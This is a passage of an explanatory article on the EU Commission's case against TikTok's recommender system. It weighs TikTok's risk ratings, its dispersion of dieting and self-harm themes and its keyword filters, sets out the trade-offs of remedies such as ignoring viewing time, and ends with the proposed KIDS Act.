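A single rating can hide a failing safeguard. If TikTok removed every video of a dangerous challenge but did nothing about repeated dieting videos, the rating for the class might fall from medium-high to medium even though Ines's feed would be unchanged. The report also contains little about what TikTok shows people after they watch a first video on a sensitive theme, so Isola finds it hard to reconstruct how the company reached its ratings for either minors or adults.

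TikTok attributes risks to adults' well-being to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". This explanation covers users' behaviour but omits the role of the recommender system, which Article 34 specifically requires companies to consider and which TikTok acknowledges elsewhere in its report.

The report is also vague about dispersion. *Measuring Risk* (Chapman and Steinberg, 2026) lists some of the themes that dispersion covers, including borderline extreme dieting and fitness, and mental-health narratives. But TikTok does not disclose how many such videos it allows in a row or in a day. It says only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

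### Removals and adoption

To support its medium rating, TikTok cites the number of videos it removed. Between July 2024 and March 2025, after reports from users, it took down 20,766 videos under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok leaves up, so, as Isola points out, removal counts do not show whether someone still receives a fifth video on the same theme. The counts are also an ambiguous measure of moderation, because they could rise if moderators got better at finding bad videos or if users posted more of them.

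TikTok also reports that by March 2025, 2,619,937 users in the EU, about 1.6% of its monthly users there, had filtered out at least one keyword or hashtag. Chapman and Steinberg question whether anyone could judge from this number if the filter works. Some of these users may have blocked words unrelated to harmful content, such as the name of a football club. A filter for "diet" would also miss a video of a flat stomach whose caption mentioned only a song.

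Low adoption limits how many users the filter can help. Even if all 2.6 million people who used it had blocked dieting words and it had worked perfectly, more than 98% of users would have gained nothing from it. The filter could still be very useful to a small group who need it, so low adoption doesn't prove that it fails.

A direct measure would count how many of the next hundred videos each user receives after watching one on a sensitive theme are on the same theme, with and without dispersion. TikTok should report the highest counts as well as the average, because repetition may be extreme for only a few people, as it was among the Melbourne patients.

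TikTok can measure how changes to its app affect use. Chapman and Steinberg describe American court documents showing that it carefully tested the effect of its screen-time tools. Managers considered a fall in use of more than 5% unacceptable. For a teenager who spent four hours a day on the app, 5% is 12 minutes. Chapman and Steinberg caution that the documents released so far mostly support the plaintiffs' arguments and contain little about the recommender system.

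### What the remedies might cost users

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Ignoring viewing time would be the most radical of these changes. The app would no longer use Ines's forty seconds of painful comparison as a reason to show her more of the same. The change is also technically possible, since the formula Twitter published in 2023 appeared to leave out how long people pause on a post.

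One drawback is that the feed would probably get worse for people who rarely give explicit feedback, such as a user who watches gardening videos to the end but never likes one. It might also get worse for a teenager who finds comfort in videos about depression but does not want to record that interest by liking them or selecting the topic.

Skipping could also stop working. When a user swipes past a video after one second, the system treats the short viewing time as a sign of dislike. If TikTok had to discard that information, Ines could no longer reduce the dieting videos by skipping them quickly, and would have to find a button each time. The Commission could avoid this by letting TikTok count quick skips against a topic but not count long viewing in its favour. It has not said publicly whether it would allow that.

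The feed would still need a way to choose videos, and popularity is an obvious substitute. That could show more idealised bodies to people who now see few of them. In Kalra's experiment in India, random feeds similarly showed more toxic posts to users who had seen few. They also cut time on the app by 35%, far more than the 5% drop that TikTok's managers would accept from a screen-time tool. A feed that still used explicit preferences would probably reduce use less than a random one, but the comparison suggests why TikTok might resist the change.

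It is also unclear which actions count as explicit preferences. The Commission objects that TikTok treats both likes and viewing time as a wish for more. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that people may like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, or save it to criticise later. If likes do not count, TikTok would have to rely on searches, topic settings and buttons, which many people seldom use.

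Ines's explicit preferences might not protect her either, because she wants a flatter stomach. In the small model, her distress after the remark settled at 16 and dieting videos filled 18% of her feed. If distress affected the feed only through viewing time, an app that ignored viewing time would reduce these videos to 2%, the share she would see without any distress, and her distress would settle at 8. But if the app asked what she liked and she chose "fitness", it might keep such videos at 10% of her feed, and her distress would settle at 12. The loop would be broken, because the app would no longer respond to a bad day with more dieting videos, but she would still see five times as many as if she had chosen nothing.

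Simpler controls would take users little effort, and Mozilla's one-click button on YouTube seemed to increase feedback. But they would still rely on the struggling user to act, and an internal TikTok document quoted by Chapman and Steinberg says minors have "minimal ability to self-regulate effectively". A limit on how often the feed repeats a sensitive theme would not depend on the user recognising the problem, though it could also restrict recovery videos that help someone else.

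The Commission's demand for regular tests is its vaguest. Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie notes that the Commission has not explained what the tests should involve, and recommends independent audits with published results. To learn whether the new feed made people feel better, TikTok would need to keep some users on the old one temporarily, which raises the same ethical problem as its American test.

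### The KIDS Act

In September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act. Martin reports that it would stop platforms from choosing children's recommendations based solely on engagement signals. Officials told journalists that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this provision.

Because of the word "solely", TikTok could argue that it already complies, since it takes "not interested" into account, even if viewing time has a hundred times as much influence. A stricter rule could cap the influence of viewing time or limit how often a feed may repeat a sensitive theme. Negotiations on the act are still under way, so legislators could tighten the wording.

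The provision is weaker than the change the Commission wants from TikTok, but it would apply to other platforms too. The Commission has been investigating rabbit holes on Instagram since May 2024 without issuing a preliminary finding on them. But the provision would protect only children, and the patients in the Melbourne study were 22 on average. It would also depend on platforms knowing who is a child. If Ines had given her age as 19 when she signed up and the app had accepted it, the app could keep learning from her watch time.
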